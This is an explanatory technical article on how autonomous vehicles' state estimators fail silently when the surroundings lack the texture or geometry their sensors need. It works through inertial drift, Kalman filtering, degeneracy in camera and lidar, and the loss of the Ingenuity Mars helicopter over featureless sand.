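# When the environment removes what a sensor depends on: silent failure in autonomous systems

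## How a machine estimates its own motion

Drones, driverless cars, warehouse robots and planetary rovers steer by a state estimate, a running calculation of the machine's own position, velocity and orientation. Onboard software updates it many times a second from sensor readings, and the controls act on the result. Most of the sensing methods it relies on work only if the surroundings have certain features. A camera, for instance, can measure motion over the ground only where the ground has visible texture. Where it has none, the camera still takes pictures and the software still produces a position and a speed, which the controls act on even if both are far from the truth. This is a silent failure, in which no part of the machine breaks and nothing indicates that the output is wrong.

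### Dead reckoning and why it drifts

A machine can track its motion without any outside reference by using an inertial measurement unit, a small package found in most phones and drones that holds three gyroscopes and three accelerometers. As Kok, Hol and Schön (2017) explain in *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation*, a gyroscope measures angular velocity, the rate at which the sensor turns, and an accelerometer measures specific force, which combines the sensor's acceleration with gravity.

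Dead reckoning turns these readings into a position by integration, or adding up small changes over time. Summing the gyroscope readings gives the orientation. The software uses the orientation to rotate the accelerometer readings into a fixed frame, where the direction of gravity is known, and then subtracts gravity to get the machine's acceleration. Summing the acceleration gives velocity, and summing the velocity gives position.

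The same sums also accumulate sensor errors. If an accelerometer has a bias, meaning that it reads too high by a constant amount b, the velocity error after t seconds is bt and the position error is bt²/2. For example, a bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, causes a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Random noise partly cancels out, but the remainder still accumulates, and the typical position error it causes grows as t to the power 3/2.

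Orientation errors usually do more damage than either, because gravity is so much larger than the accelerations of most vehicles. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, works through the case. If the estimated orientation is off by a small tilt, the subtraction of gravity goes slightly wrong and some of it leaks into the horizontal axes, where it looks like real acceleration. A tilt of 0.05 degrees leaves 0.0086 m/s², which the formula above turns into 3.9 metres after 30 seconds. (Woodman prints 7.7 metres, a figure that omits the factor of one half.)

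Woodman also measured the drift, using 500 one-minute recordings from a stationary motion-capture sensor. By the end of a recording, the calculated position was on average 152.67 metres from the start. Only 1.76 metres of that was vertical, as expected from a tilt error. Replacing the noisy accelerometer readings with perfect ones made almost no difference, so the gyroscopes were the source of the drift. That hardware is nearly twenty years old, but newer devices also drift. When Kok and colleagues left a Sony smartphone lying on a table, its calculated position drifted several metres in ten seconds.

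Better instruments slow the drift. In Woodman's comparison of two Honeywell products, a laser gyroscope held its bias steady to 0.0035 degrees per hour, while the specification for a micromachined one allowed up to 70. The laser unit weighed 454 grams and covered a single axis; the micromachined one weighed 136 grams and covered three. A submarine can carry the laser unit, but a small drone cannot, so it needs another source of information to limit the drift. Even the simplest corrections depend on something outside the sensor. *IDOL* (2021), a paper on inertial localization, mentions foot-mounted units that reset their errors each time the walker's foot rests on the ground, which works as long as the foot is actually still.

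### Following features from one measurement to the next

Software can correct the machine's motion estimate by tracking features in camera or laser scanner data. Features are distinctive spots or shapes that the software can find again in the next measurement. If they have shifted in the data and the scene is still, the machine must have moved.

NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity estimated its own motion with parts made largely for phones and hobby drones. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Ingenuity Helicopter*, it carried an inertial unit, a laser rangefinder that measured the distance to the ground 50 times a second, and a downward-facing camera that took 30 images a second. An algorithm called FAST searched an image for corner-like points, where one pixel contrasts with an unbroken arc of pixels around it. A tracking routine then located each point in the next image by shifting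 a small patch from around the point over that image until the difference in brightness was smallest.

Some patches are much easier to find again than others. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (Alberico, Delaune and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard way to score this. The software measures how fast brightness changes across and down the image at every pixel in the patch, collects the squares and products of those rates in a two-by-two matrix, and uses the smaller of the matrix's two eigenvalues as the score. The eigenvalues express how strongly brightness varies along two perpendicular directions. At a corner, both are large. Along a straight edge, one is close to zero because the patch looks the same when it slides along the edge. On smooth sand, both are close to zero, and the patch matches its surroundings equally well almost anywhere. The software accepts a patch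 only if its score exceeds a set threshold.

A shift in the image gives only an angle, which is not enough to determine how far the vehicle moved. Suppose a feature directly below a drone shifts by a hundredth of a radian. The drone has moved 10 centimetres if it is flying at a height of 10 metres, but 20 centimetres if it is at 20 metres. A single camera cannot distinguish these cases. Accelerometers can help while the vehicle speeds up or slows down, but they provide no useful signal at constant velocity, so Alberico and colleagues add an altimeter.

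A laser scanner measures distances directly by timing the return of light pulses from surrounding surfaces, which produces a cloud of points. Software then looks for the movement that best aligns the newest cloud with the previous one. It relies on corners, poles and the edges of walls, as a camera-based system relies on textured patches.

Feature tracking slows drift but seldom eliminates it. Ingenuity's navigation software, MAVeN, compared each image with a stored base image and chose a new base image whenever too many features had left the view. Each change carried over a small error. The rangefinder limited the height error, but the errors in horizontal position and heading grew throughout the flight.

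### One cycle of a Kalman filter

The inertial prediction and the camera's measurement never quite agree, and the usual way to combine them is a Kalman filter. The filter keeps an estimate and a stated uncertainty, which is the size of error it reports for that estimate. For a single quantity, the stated uncertainty is a variance, whose square root is the typical error. For several quantities, it is a covariance matrix, which also records how their errors are correlated. *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (Chiani, Petris and Win, 2026) derives the method from least squares. The derivation assumes that the noise averages to zero and has a known variance, but not that it follows a particular distribution.

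In one dimension, let x be the estimated position and P its variance. A cycle then runs as follows.

1. Predict. Add the expected movement u to get the predicted position x⁻ = x + u. Movement is never perfectly predictable, so the variance grows by an amount Q: P⁻ = P + Q.
2. Compare. Subtract the prediction from the new measurement z. The difference, z − x⁻, is the innovation.
3. Weight. Compute the gain K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), where R is the variance assigned to the measurement. The gain lies between 0 and 1 and comes close to 1 when the measurement is much more certain than the prediction.
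4. Update. The new estimate is x⁻ + K(z − x⁻), and its variance is (1 − K)P⁻.

Chiani and colleagues give the example of a robot moving along a line at about 4 m/s, with its position measured every half second. The robot starts from zero, so its predicted position at the first measurement is 2.0 metres. The variance of this prediction is 1.26, made up of 1 for the uncertain starting position, 0.25 for the uncertain speed over half a second, and 0.01 for unpredictable movement. The sensor reads 1.8 metres, with a variance of 0.04. The gain is therefore 1.26 / 1.30 = 0.969 and the innovation is −0.2, so the updated position is 2.0 − 0.969 × 0.2 = 1.806 metres. The variance falls to 0.0388, which reduces the typical error from more than a metre to about 20 centimetres.

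The result is close to the measurement only because the measurement was assigned the smaller variance. If the variances were swapped, with 0.04 for the prediction and 1.26 for the measurement, the result would be 1.994 metres. Nothing in the cycle checks whether the variances match the sensor's current performance. Engineers usually set Q and R by trial and adjustment, and a value of R that suits a camera over gravel may be badly wrong over snow.

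The formula for the new variance also does not include the reading z. If the sensor had read 5.0 metres in the example, the estimate would have jumped to 4.91, but the stated variance would still have been 0.0388. The basic filter can therefore report a small uncertainty around a wrong position, which is called overconfidence. The full example tracks speed too, and because errors in speed and position are correlated, the filter uses the same innovation to correct both. A reading of 5.0 would also have raised the estimated speed from 4 to about 5.2 m/s, even though no sensor measured speed.

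Real vehicles turn, and turning makes the equations nonlinear. The extended Kalman filter handles this by replacing each curve with a straight-line approximation at every step. Lecture notes from York University (2009) call it probably the most popular tool for state estimation in robotics, but warn that it can perform very poorly when the equations are strongly nonlinear. MAVeN is an extended Kalman filter with 21 numbers in its state.

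### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable systems give separate meanings to words that ordinary speech mixes up. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A corroded connector in a drone's rangefinder is a fault. The wrong height it leaves in the computer's memory is an error, and the failure comes when the drone acts on that height and descends too fast. Many errors never get so far, because the system overwrites the wrong value or has no use for it. (In estimation theory "error" has its plainer sense, the gap between an estimate and the truth, and some gap is always present.)

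A corroded connector fits this scheme easily. Bare ground under a working camera fits it less well, since every component works as its data sheet describes. Avižienis and colleagues recognize that a service can comply with its specification and still fail, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. They count unwarranted assumptions among these specification faults, along with omissions in the description of the system's operating environment. On this reading, the fault was in the design documents before the machine left the workshop. One can also describe the bare ground as an external fault that does harm only because the design has a weakness. The choice matters in practice because blaming the specification leads to a change of design, while blaming the terrain may lead only to a warning about where not to fly. Often nobody identifies a fault of this kind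 until the failure has happened.

When robotics engineers call a failure silent, they usually mean that the system delivers a wrong position on time and without a warning. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure, and use "silent failure" to mean that the system delivers no output at all.

### What the sensors need from the world

An environmental assumption is a condition the surroundings must meet for a sensing method to give correct results. The method has this requirement whether or not anyone has tested the machine. Data are out-of-distribution when they come from conditions other than those a system was designed, trained or tested for, so whether data count as out-of-distribution depends on how people prepared the system.

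Ingenuity's first flights show the difference between an environmental assumption and the conditions a system was prepared for. Its navigation algorithm, MAVeN, assumed that every feature was a point on a ground plane of known slope. NASA prepared for narrower conditions, a 10-by-10-metre airfield chosen because it was flat and unobstructed. A flat plain of an unfamiliar colour would still satisfy the assumption despite being outside those conditions, while a boulder in the middle of a well-rehearsed airfield would violate it.

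Engineers can sometimes remove an assumption from a system's design. Alberico and colleagues did so for a proposed helicopter that might descend into Valles Marineris, a Martian canyon system where elevation varies by up to 8,000 metres and no single plane describes the ground. Their method assumes nothing about the shape of the terrain. It takes the rangefinder's distance to one tracked point, and the filter spreads that information to the other points. The method outperformed existing ones in simulation, but it still needs points that score high enough to track, and Ingenuity's last flight had too few of them.

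Visual odometry, which estimates motion from camera images, requires sufficient light, a static scene with enough texture, and enough overlap between consecutive images, according to a 2011 tutorial in *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*. Other common sensors have their own requirements.

| Sensor | What it contributes | What it needs | Where the need may go unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Motion relative to visible features | Light, texture, a mostly still scene | Smooth sand, fresh snow, darkness |
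| Laser scanner | Motion relative to surrounding shapes | Varied geometry within range | A long, plain tunnel |
| Laser or radar altimeter | Distance to the ground | A surface that reflects enough of the beam | Still water, thick dust |
| Satellite navigation receiver | Absolute position | A clear signal from at least four satellites | Indoors, between tall buildings, under jamming |
| Magnetometer | Heading | An undisturbed magnetic field | Near steel structures, on Mars |

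Designers plan for some of these gaps. Ingenuity's engineers expected that the rotors might raise enough dust to blind the camera and rangefinder, so the helicopter flew on its inertial unit alone below a height of one metre, for a couple of seconds at a time. They could do this because they knew in advance when the sensors might be blinded and for how long. Usually a gap comes without warning and lasts for an unknown time. What happens to the state estimate during such a gap, and what can the onboard data reveal about it before the machine acts on it?

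## The environmental assumption: Ingenuity over featureless sand

Ingenuity, a 1.8-kilogram NASA helicopter, flew on Mars from April 2021 until January 2024, when it hit a sandy slope while moving sideways and its rotor blades broke. Its sensors, battery and computers still worked afterwards. The navigation camera needed visible detail on the ground, and the sand had too little of it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the helicopter for NASA, has published enough about the design and the last flights to trace most of the steps that led to the crash.

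### How Ingenuity estimated its speed

Like almost all helicopters, Ingenuity was unstable and needed constant control corrections to stay upright. Nobody on Earth could make those corrections, because a radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars. Mars also has no satellite navigation and no strong magnetic field, so the helicopter had to calculate its own motion. Grip, Lam and colleagues described the method in *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter* while NASA was still assembling the helicopter.

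1. Set the starting tilt. Before takeoff, an inclinometer measures how far the helicopter leans on its legs. The software also uses this period at rest to estimate the biases of the inertial sensors.
2. Predict. The accelerometers deliver 1,600 readings a second and the gyroscopes 3,200. The software filters both down to 500 a second and integrates them into position, velocity and orientation.
3. Choose features. The software divides a base image of 640 by 480 pixels into nine equal tiles and keeps the 28 corner-like points with the highest contrast in each, or 252 at most. The tiles spread the points over the image, so that one patch of rocks cannot supply them all.
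4. Find them again. In each new image, 30 times a second, a tracking routine searches for the small patch around every point. The gyroscope readings supply a first guess of where the patch has moved. The search starts on shrunken copies of the image and finishes at full size.
5. Discard bad matches. A procedure called RANSAC fits a motion to small random samples of the points, keeps the motion that agrees with the most points, and drops the rest. The fit assumes that all the points lie on one plane, so it also drops points that stick up well above the ground.
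6. Correct. The filter extends a line from the camera through each point of the base image until it meets an assumed ground plane, and takes that as the feature's location. It then predicts where the feature should appear in the newest image. The gap between the predicted and the actual place is an innovation, which the filter uses to correct its state. The laser altimeter's distance to the ground produces another.

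The filter's state has 21 numbers, three each for Ingenuity's position, velocity, orientation, accelerometer bias, and gyroscope bias, the camera's position when it took the base image, and the camera's orientation at that moment.

The altimeter keeps the helicopter's estimates of height and vertical speed accurate. The camera corrects the estimate of horizontal speed and, while the helicopter is moving, those of roll and pitch. The estimates of horizontal position and heading still drift, so JPL used a picture taken just before touchdown to work out where the helicopter had landed. When the camera's corrections stop, the helicopter has only its inertial sensors to estimate horizontal speed.

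### Texture and flatness

The method assumes that the ground has texture, meaning enough distinctive points to track, and that it is close to a plane of known slope. A boulder field meets only the first assumption, a level sheet of fine sand meets only the second, and steep sand ripples meet neither well.

Uneven ground distorts the camera's measurement. Suppose the helicopter flies at 2 m/s over features 9 metres below it, while the filter uses a distance of 10 metres. The features move past at 2/9 of a radian per second, which the filter multiplies by 10 to get 2.22 m/s, 11 percent too fast. The error shrinks as the helicopter slows and disappears in a perfectly still hover, because features that do not move in the image imply zero speed at any distance. Slopes cause a further problem, according to NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* (2022). Over hills, the software calculated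 that the helicopter was veering when it was not, and the controls then made it veer to compensate.

Bare ground takes the measurement away, and it does so by degrees. Fewer points mean a weaker correction, and they also make bad matches harder to reject. Four points are enough to define how one view of a plane maps onto another. Among 200 good points, a handful of bad ones cannot produce a rival motion with much support. Among ten, they might. (The helicopter's own shadow, which moves with it, can supply such points.)

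The texture a camera can see also depends on its height. *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters* (Delaune, 2021) gives the width of one camera pixel as 3.6 milliradians, which covers 1.8 centimetres of ground from a height of 5 metres and 4.3 centimetres from 12. Three-centimetre pebbles that give good corners from 5 metres may blur into an even grey from 12. Larger ripples stay visible, but a long, straight crest is only an edge, so the image of it doesn't show how far the camera has moved along it.

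JPL's engineers gave flatness a good deal of attention. They planned flights over ground whose height varied by about a tenth of the flying height. They also made the software take a new base image at least every third of a second, which, Delaune notes, made it less sensitive to slopes. Grip and colleagues name rough terrain and long-term drift, but not missing texture, as the algorithm's two main disadvantages.

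They accepted those disadvantages because the system, in their words, "degrades gracefully and predictably" under stress. The evidence came from outdoor flights with the navigation hardware on a commercial drone. Pushing the system beyond its normal range mainly made its estimates of horizontal position less accurate. Its velocity estimates, which matter more for keeping a helicopter stable, remained accurate. In 247 simulated flights with random variations in wind, sensor errors, terrain shape and texture, the helicopter always touched down well within its limits, including a maximum sideways speed of 0.5 m/s. Grip and colleagues do not report how bare the barest simulated ground was.

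### Drift in the first thirteen flights

NASA planned five flights in 30 days. Delaune lists the design values as a height of 5 metres, a range of 300 metres and a duration of 90 seconds. By December 2021 Ingenuity had made 16 flights and had reached 12 metres, 625 metres and 170 seconds. The slides also compare where the software placed the helicopter at landing with where it really was. Some of the results:

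| Flight | Distance (m) | Greatest height (m) | Position error at landing (m) | Error as share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 266 | 5 | 5.69 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 129 | 10 | 1.89 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 215 | 10 | 6.04 | 2.8% |
| 9 | 625 | 10 | 38.51 | 6.2% |
| 11 | 385 | 12 | 20.2 | 5.2% |
| 13 | 210 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.3% |

Delaune puts the drift at 1 to 2 percent during the five demonstration flights and 2 to 6 percent afterwards. The worst case was Flight 9, which crossed an ancient lake bed with sharp slopes. Nearly all of its error was to one side of the planned track, and its heading was off by 7.8 degrees at the end. A heading error that grew evenly to 7.8 degrees along a straight 625-metre path would put the helicopter about 42 metres off to the side, close to the measured 38 metres.

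On Mars as well, Ingenuity's navigation degraded gracefully, as promised, when the ground was not flat. The helicopter landed tens of metres from its estimated position, but its velocity estimates stayed accurate and it flew smoothly.

Flight 6 was less smooth because of an ordinary fault in the image pipeline. About 54 seconds after takeoff, the helicopter lost a single navigation image, and every later image carried the wrong timestamp. NASA later explained that the filter kept correcting for errors that did not exist. Engineers can locate and repair this kind of fault, whereas a failure caused by bare sand leaves them no faulty part to fix.

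The team kept raising the limits. Grip and colleagues had planned for horizontal speeds of up to 2 m/s, but Ingenuity flew at up to 6.5 m/s on Flight 49, according to NASA. On Flight 61 it climbed to 24 metres, a record according to NASA's *Mars Report* (2024). Georgakis (2025) notes in *A Map-based Localization System for Ingenuity using Deep Image Matching* that the altimeter allowed it to go no higher.

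In November 2022 JPL also installed new software. It used elevation maps of the crater to correct the assumption that the ground was flat, and it chose landing spots free of rocks. NASA's announcement describes no change for ground without texture.

### Flights 70, 71 and 72

On 22 December 2023 Ingenuity made its 70th flight, 12 metres above the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had yet crossed. JPL published a photograph from that flight as *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). SpaceNews reported from a briefing in December 2024 that Travis Brown, the helicopter's chief engineer, described the navigation system as "starting to struggle" on this flight, though its performance was still within the range of earlier flights.

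Flight 71 followed on 6 January 2024, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The little helicopter that could*. This time the trouble with visual navigation triggered an emergency landing, the software's standard response to a serious anomaly. Ingenuity touched down while moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times the design limit. It bounced and ploughed through the sand but showed no sign of damage.

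The emergency landing left the team unsure of the helicopter's exact position. Flight 72, on 18 January, was a short vertical hop to check the systems and photograph the surroundings. The times below come from JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024).

- From takeoff to 19 seconds, Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures. At the climb rate of 1 m/s in the original design, the climb alone would have filled the first 12 seconds.
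- At 19 seconds it began to descend.
- At around 20 seconds the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track.
- By 32 seconds it was on the ground, and communications had stopped.

Ingenuity descended 12 metres in 13 seconds, close to the planned 1 m/s. This suggests that the vertical part of the estimate, which relied on the altimeter and not on texture, remained sound. Håvard Grip, who led the control design and was Ingenuity's first pilot, told CBS News that the helicopter most likely could not determine its horizontal speed and landed moving sideways well above its limit (*Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs for follow-on*).

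The failure on Flight 72 was therefore not completely silent. The onboard data showed that the features had run out, and on Flight 71 the software had even responded to the problem. But a low feature count indicates only that the horizontal velocity estimate may be wrong, not by how much or in which direction, and a helicopter needs an accurate estimate to land, even in an emergency.

### How a small tilt becomes sideways speed

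A simple calculation illustrates how quickly speed can build up unnoticed. It is not a reconstruction of Flight 72, since JPL's public accounts give no figure for the tilt error.

Suppose a helicopter hovering on Mars leans one degree to the right while its state estimate indicates that it is level. Its thrust tilts with it, and the sideways part of that thrust accelerates the helicopter at 3.71 × tan 1°, or 0.065 m/s², where 3.71 m/s² is Martian gravity. The accelerometers lean with the body, so they register a force along the body's vertical axis and nothing sideways, just as they would in a level hover. The software calculates a sideways acceleration of zero, and the controls make no correction.

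Flight 72 landed roughly 12 seconds after the loss of features. After 12 seconds, the helicopter is moving at 0.065 × 12 ≈ 0.8 m/s and has slid almost 5 metres. It passes the design limit of 0.5 m/s after less than 8 seconds. On Earth, where gravity is stronger, the same tilt would produce about 2 m/s in the same time.

The final speed depends on how the tilt error develops. If the error grew evenly from zero to one degree over the 12 seconds, the helicopter would reach only 0.4 m/s, which is within the limit. It would take a constant error of about 3.2 degrees to reach Flight 71's 2.5 m/s from rest in that time. A smaller error would be enough if the helicopter already had an unnoticed sideways speed when the features ran out.

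The helicopter was already designed to fly without the camera for the first metre of the climb and the last metre of the descent. With a constant one-degree error, two seconds of inertial flight add 0.13 m/s, which the landing gear could easily absorb. The loss of features on Flight 72 lasted several times longer than either of these planned gaps.

### How the blades broke

Engineers from JPL and AeroVironment, which helped design the helicopter, reconstructed the landing from limited telemetry, photographs and a structural analysis of the blades. They concluded that Ingenuity most likely hit the side of a sand ripple at high horizontal speed. Grip said the slope was probably the steepest Ingenuity had ever landed on. The impact would have made the helicopter pitch and roll abruptly to line up with the slope, forcing the rotor to turn with it.

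Ingenuity's blades had no hinges to let them flap freely, so a sudden rotation of the body bent them. At the maximum design speed of 2,800 revolutions a minute, the blade tips move at about 177 m/s. Grip and colleagues had limited the body's rotation at touchdown to 40 degrees a second. Standard rotor mechanics implies that even at that limit, a blade tip at that rotor speed would undergo an up-and-down acceleration of about 25 times Earth's gravity on every turn.

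All four blades snapped about a third of the way in from the tip, at their weakest point. The damaged rotor then shook so hard that the rest of one blade tore off at the root. The rotor drew more and more power until communications failed. The Perseverance rover later photographed part of a blade lying about 15 metres from the helicopter.

In January 2024 the team thought the blades had struck the ground. They dropped this idea after later analysis, and Grip told CBS News that none of the blades touched the surface during the landing. All four blades broke in similar ways, which suggested that they had carried similar loads. This fits bending better than a series of separate impacts.

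Telemetry recorded the shortage of features, but the investigators inferred the sideways speed on Flight 72 from signs that the helicopter had bounced, ploughed through the sand and thrown it away from the landing gear. They could not settle the exact order of events around touchdown. According to SpaceNews, they also could not rule out that fatigue, or unseen damage from Flight 71, had caused the blades to break just before landing rather than just after.

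If hidden damage from Flight 71 weakened the blades, bare sand still led to the loss, but through the earlier flight. If fatigue from three years of flying contributed, the sand played a smaller part. A helicopter that lost a blade in the air might also come down sideways, so the marks on the ground alone are not enough to identify the cause. Navigation failure is still the best-supported cause because the terrain had few features on two flights in a row. Grip named degraded navigation over visually bland terrain as the root cause, possibly combined with steep local slopes.

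The investigators recommended better navigation over ground with few features and more robust handling of telemetry when something goes wrong. The second recommendation would help later investigators as much as the aircraft, because little data survived from the last moments of Flight 72. In December 2024 JPL announced that the full assessment would appear as a NASA technical report within weeks. Two years later no public copy seems to exist, so the details of the analysis are hard to check.

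### A design error, or use far beyond the design?

JPL designed Ingenuity for a short demonstration over flat, pebbly ground. The helicopter completed that demonstration, then flew for almost three years and covered more than 30 times the planned distance. On this view, it was lost in conditions its designers had never claimed it could handle. JPL's caption to the Flight 70 photograph describes the featureless terrain as something "which the navigation system was not designed for". The designers also had no obvious reason to add weight for such terrain. Another sensor for sideways speed would have taken up part of a 1.8-kilogram budget to handle ground that the planned flights would avoid.

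Engineers already knew that camera-based navigation could fail over bare ground on Mars. In 2004, one of NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers lost its visual odometry on the mission's 235th Martian day because the software could not extract enough useful features. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) recounts the case and describes regions without visual texture as prevalent on Mars. Rover operators dealt with the problem by pointing the camera mast at ground with more texture, but Ingenuity's camera was fixed and pointed straight down.

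The claim of graceful degradation was also broader than the evidence for it. Grip and colleagues had good reason to expect that uneven terrain would spoil the position estimate first and leave velocity usable. But bare sand affected velocity directly, and the helicopter had no other way to measure it. An operator who relied on the general claim would have expected trouble to appear as a growing position error, with time to react. Seventy flights without a crash could easily have strengthened that expectation, even though few tested it over sand.

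The original design suited the five flights it had to make, but the team carried its assumptions over to a much longer mission. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, this was a specification fault, because an assumption that was reasonable for one airfield became unwarranted when the helicopter began following a rover across a crater. When the flatness assumption caused difficulties, the team revised it in software using elevation maps. Texture was a harder problem, because software can extract only limited information from an image of blank sand and nobody could fit a new sensor on Mars.

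The decision to fly again after Flight 71 is easier to defend. Ingenuity was already among the ripples, so any further flight had to start there. On the ground, it could have done little except report the weather, which it continued to do after the crash.

### Navigation for the next helicopters

Most of JPL's published work on successors to Ingenuity has relaxed the flatness assumption further. The elevation maps installed in 2022 were limited because the software needed a fairly accurate estimate of the helicopter's position to look up the right terrain. A position error like the 38 metres on Flight 9 could make it use the wrong slope.

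Range-visual-inertial odometry, which combines an altimeter, a camera and inertial sensors, does not need the map. In the version Delaune presented in 2021, the software joins neighbouring features into triangles and assumes only that each triangle is flat. The altimeter's beam hits one triangle, and the measured distance sets the scale of the scene. The method ran 30 times a second on one core of a phone processor in outdoor flight tests.

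Alberico and colleagues removed this remaining assumption of flatness because their proposed helicopter would begin navigating as high as 12,000 metres, where a single triangle can span a canyon wall. Neither version solves the problem of smooth sand, because the corners of the triangles and the single ranged point that replaces them must all be distinctive enough to track.

Maps can also supply an absolute position. In *Advanced Navigation for Future Mars Rotorcraft*, Brockers, Delaune and colleagues (2021) matched images from a drone to an aerial map as detailed as those made from Mars orbit. At heights of 20, 35 and 50 metres, at least 98 percent of the position estimates were within 2 metres of the true position. Accuracy fell significantly below 20 metres. The method could correct drift like that on Flight 9, but it would help much less in a descent from 12 metres, when a helicopter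 needs to know its speed to within half a metre per second.

JPL must now prepare for SkyFall, a new mission that is to send three helicopters to Mars in December 2028 (JPL, *NASA's SkyFall Helicopters at Work*). They would travel on NASA's first nuclear rocket, a pairing that some experts question (David, 2026, *A shotgun marriage*).

In 2025 JPL also began testing navigation over bland terrain. JPL's *NASA Tests Drones in Death Valley, Preps for Martian Sands and Skies* (2025) describes how a team from the Extended Robust Aerial Autonomy project flew three research drones in the California desert in late April and early September. The team chose the Mesquite Flats dunes in Death Valley and the Dumont Dunes in the Mojave Desert for their lack of features, and a rocky area called Mars Hill for landing tests among obstacles. The flights produced findings on how different camera filters help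 the drones track the ground, and on algorithms that guide them to safe landings in cluttered terrain. JPL has not said how accurately the drones estimated their speed over the dunes.

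## Observability: what cannot be measured when features are missing

Over smooth sand, Ingenuity's camera kept taking pictures, but comparing them revealed little about the helicopter's sideways speed. In estimation theory, a quantity is observable if the available measurements contain enough information to determine it. Degeneracy is the loss of that information in one or more directions because of the surroundings. A quantity can also be unobservable for other reasons. For example, a drone flying at constant speed with one camera and no altimeter cannot determine its height, however many features the ground has.

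Taking more measurements reduces the error from noise but does not resolve degeneracy. Averaging n independent measurements divides the typical random error by √n, so if a rangefinder has 2 cm of noise, a hundred readings determine the distance to about 2 mm. In a degenerate direction, the measurement is the same whatever the true value is, so a hundred readings contain no more information about that value than one. In practice, the two problems are hard to tell apart because noise can make a degenerate direction look measurable.

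### Blank walls and stripes

Suppose a camera faces a wall and slides parallel to it. If the wall is a single flat colour, any movement fits the images equally well. If it has vertical stripes, the image contains only vertical edges, so the camera can measure sideways motion but not vertical motion.

The two-by-two brightness matrix used to score image patches also describes this case. Let g be the brightness gradient at a pixel, the vector of its rates of change across and down the image. A small image shift s changes the pixel's brightness by about g·s, so the squared changes over all pixels add up to sᵀGs, where G is the sum of ggᵀ. Suppose 400 pixels lie on the edges of stripes, where brightness changes by 10 grey levels per pixel across the image and not at all down it. G then has 40,000 in its first entry and zeros elsewhere. With camera noise of 2 grey levels, the typical error in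 the sideways shift is 2/√40,000, or 0.01 pixel. The same formula divides by zero for the vertical shift, so that shift cannot be measured. Ten times as many images would raise the first entry to 400,000, but the vertical shift would still be unmeasurable because the other entries would remain zero.

*DGV-DLIVO* (Zhang, 2026) uses this matrix, G, to choose which parts of an image to track in a tunnel. The software takes the direction in which a laser scanner measures motion poorly, projects it onto the image as a unit vector w, and computes wᵀGw for each patch, with G scaled for patch size. It drops patches with a low value, such as those on a cable running along the wall, and keeps patches such as those on a joint that crosses the wall.

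Evenly spaced stripes add another ambiguity, because a shift of exactly one stripe spacing looks like no shift. The possible positions are separated by positions that can be ruled out, whereas *LiLi* (Hulchuk, Bayer and Faigl, 2026) defines degeneracy as a continuous range of possible positions. The matrix G describes only small shifts, so it cannot reveal the ambiguity caused by repeating patterns.

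### A laser scanner in a smooth tunnel

A laser scanner in a tunnel can measure its distance from the walls and roof, but not its position along the tunnel, because the cross-section looks the same a metre further on. The number of movements it cannot measure depends on the shape of its surroundings. In a horseshoe-shaped tunnel, it cannot measure movement along the tunnel's length but can measure all other movements, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM*. In a round pipe, it also cannot measure rotation about the pipe's axis. On open, flat ground, it cannot measure movement along either horizontal axis or rotation about the vertical axis.

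The iterative closest point (ICP) algorithm is the usual way to align a new scan with a map. *X-ICP* (Tuna, Nubert and colleagues, 2022) sets out the common point-to-plane form of ICP.

1. Place the new points in the map using a predicted position and orientation.
2. Match each point p with the nearest map point q, and find the normal n there, a vector of length one at right angles to the surface.
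3. Compute the residual n·(Rp + t − q), where R is a rotation and t a shift. This is the distance from the moved point to the plane of the surface.
4. Find the R and t that make the sum of the squared residuals smallest, apply them, and return to step 2 until the result settles.

Each residual measures only the distance perpendicular to a surface, so sliding a point along a wall doesn't change it. For a small rotation ω and a small shift t, the residual changes by (p × n)·ω + n·t, where p is the point and n is the surface normal. Each match therefore gives a row of six numbers, three from p × n and three from n, and stacking the rows gives a matrix J.

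The six-by-six matrix JᵀJ, which roboticists call the Hessian, shows how precisely the matches determine the answer. Its eigenvectors are six independent directions of motion, each with an eigenvalue λ. Moving a distance d from the best fit along one of these directions raises the sum of squared residuals by λd². If the residuals have independent noise of typical size σ, the typical error in that direction is σ/√λ. Each eigenvalue therefore measures how much information the matches provide about its direction. Doubling the number of points doubles every nonzero eigenvalue but leaves any zero eigenvalue at zero.

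### How noise creates false information

In an illustrative case that ignores rotation, a scanner in the middle of a round, perfectly smooth tunnel measures 1,000 evenly spread wall points with 2 cm of range noise. The true normals are all at right angles to the tunnel. The two crosswise directions each have an eigenvalue of 500, which gives a typical error of 0.02/√500 m, or 0.9 mm. The eigenvalue along the tunnel is zero, so the scan contains no information about forward movement.

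The software estimates each normal by fitting a small plane to neighbouring points, which are noisy, so the estimates are noisy too. Suppose they typically lean forwards or backwards by 0.05 radian, about 3 degrees. Each normal then has a component of about 0.05 along the tunnel. The square of that is 0.0025, and a thousand of them add up to a false eigenvalue of 2.5. The error formula now gives 0.02/√2.5, or about 1.3 cm, for a direction in which the scan measured nothing.

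A denser scan makes the calculated accuracy more misleading. With 100,000 points, the false eigenvalue is 250 and the calculated accuracy improves to 1.3 mm, because the formula treats errors in the normals as real detail on the wall.

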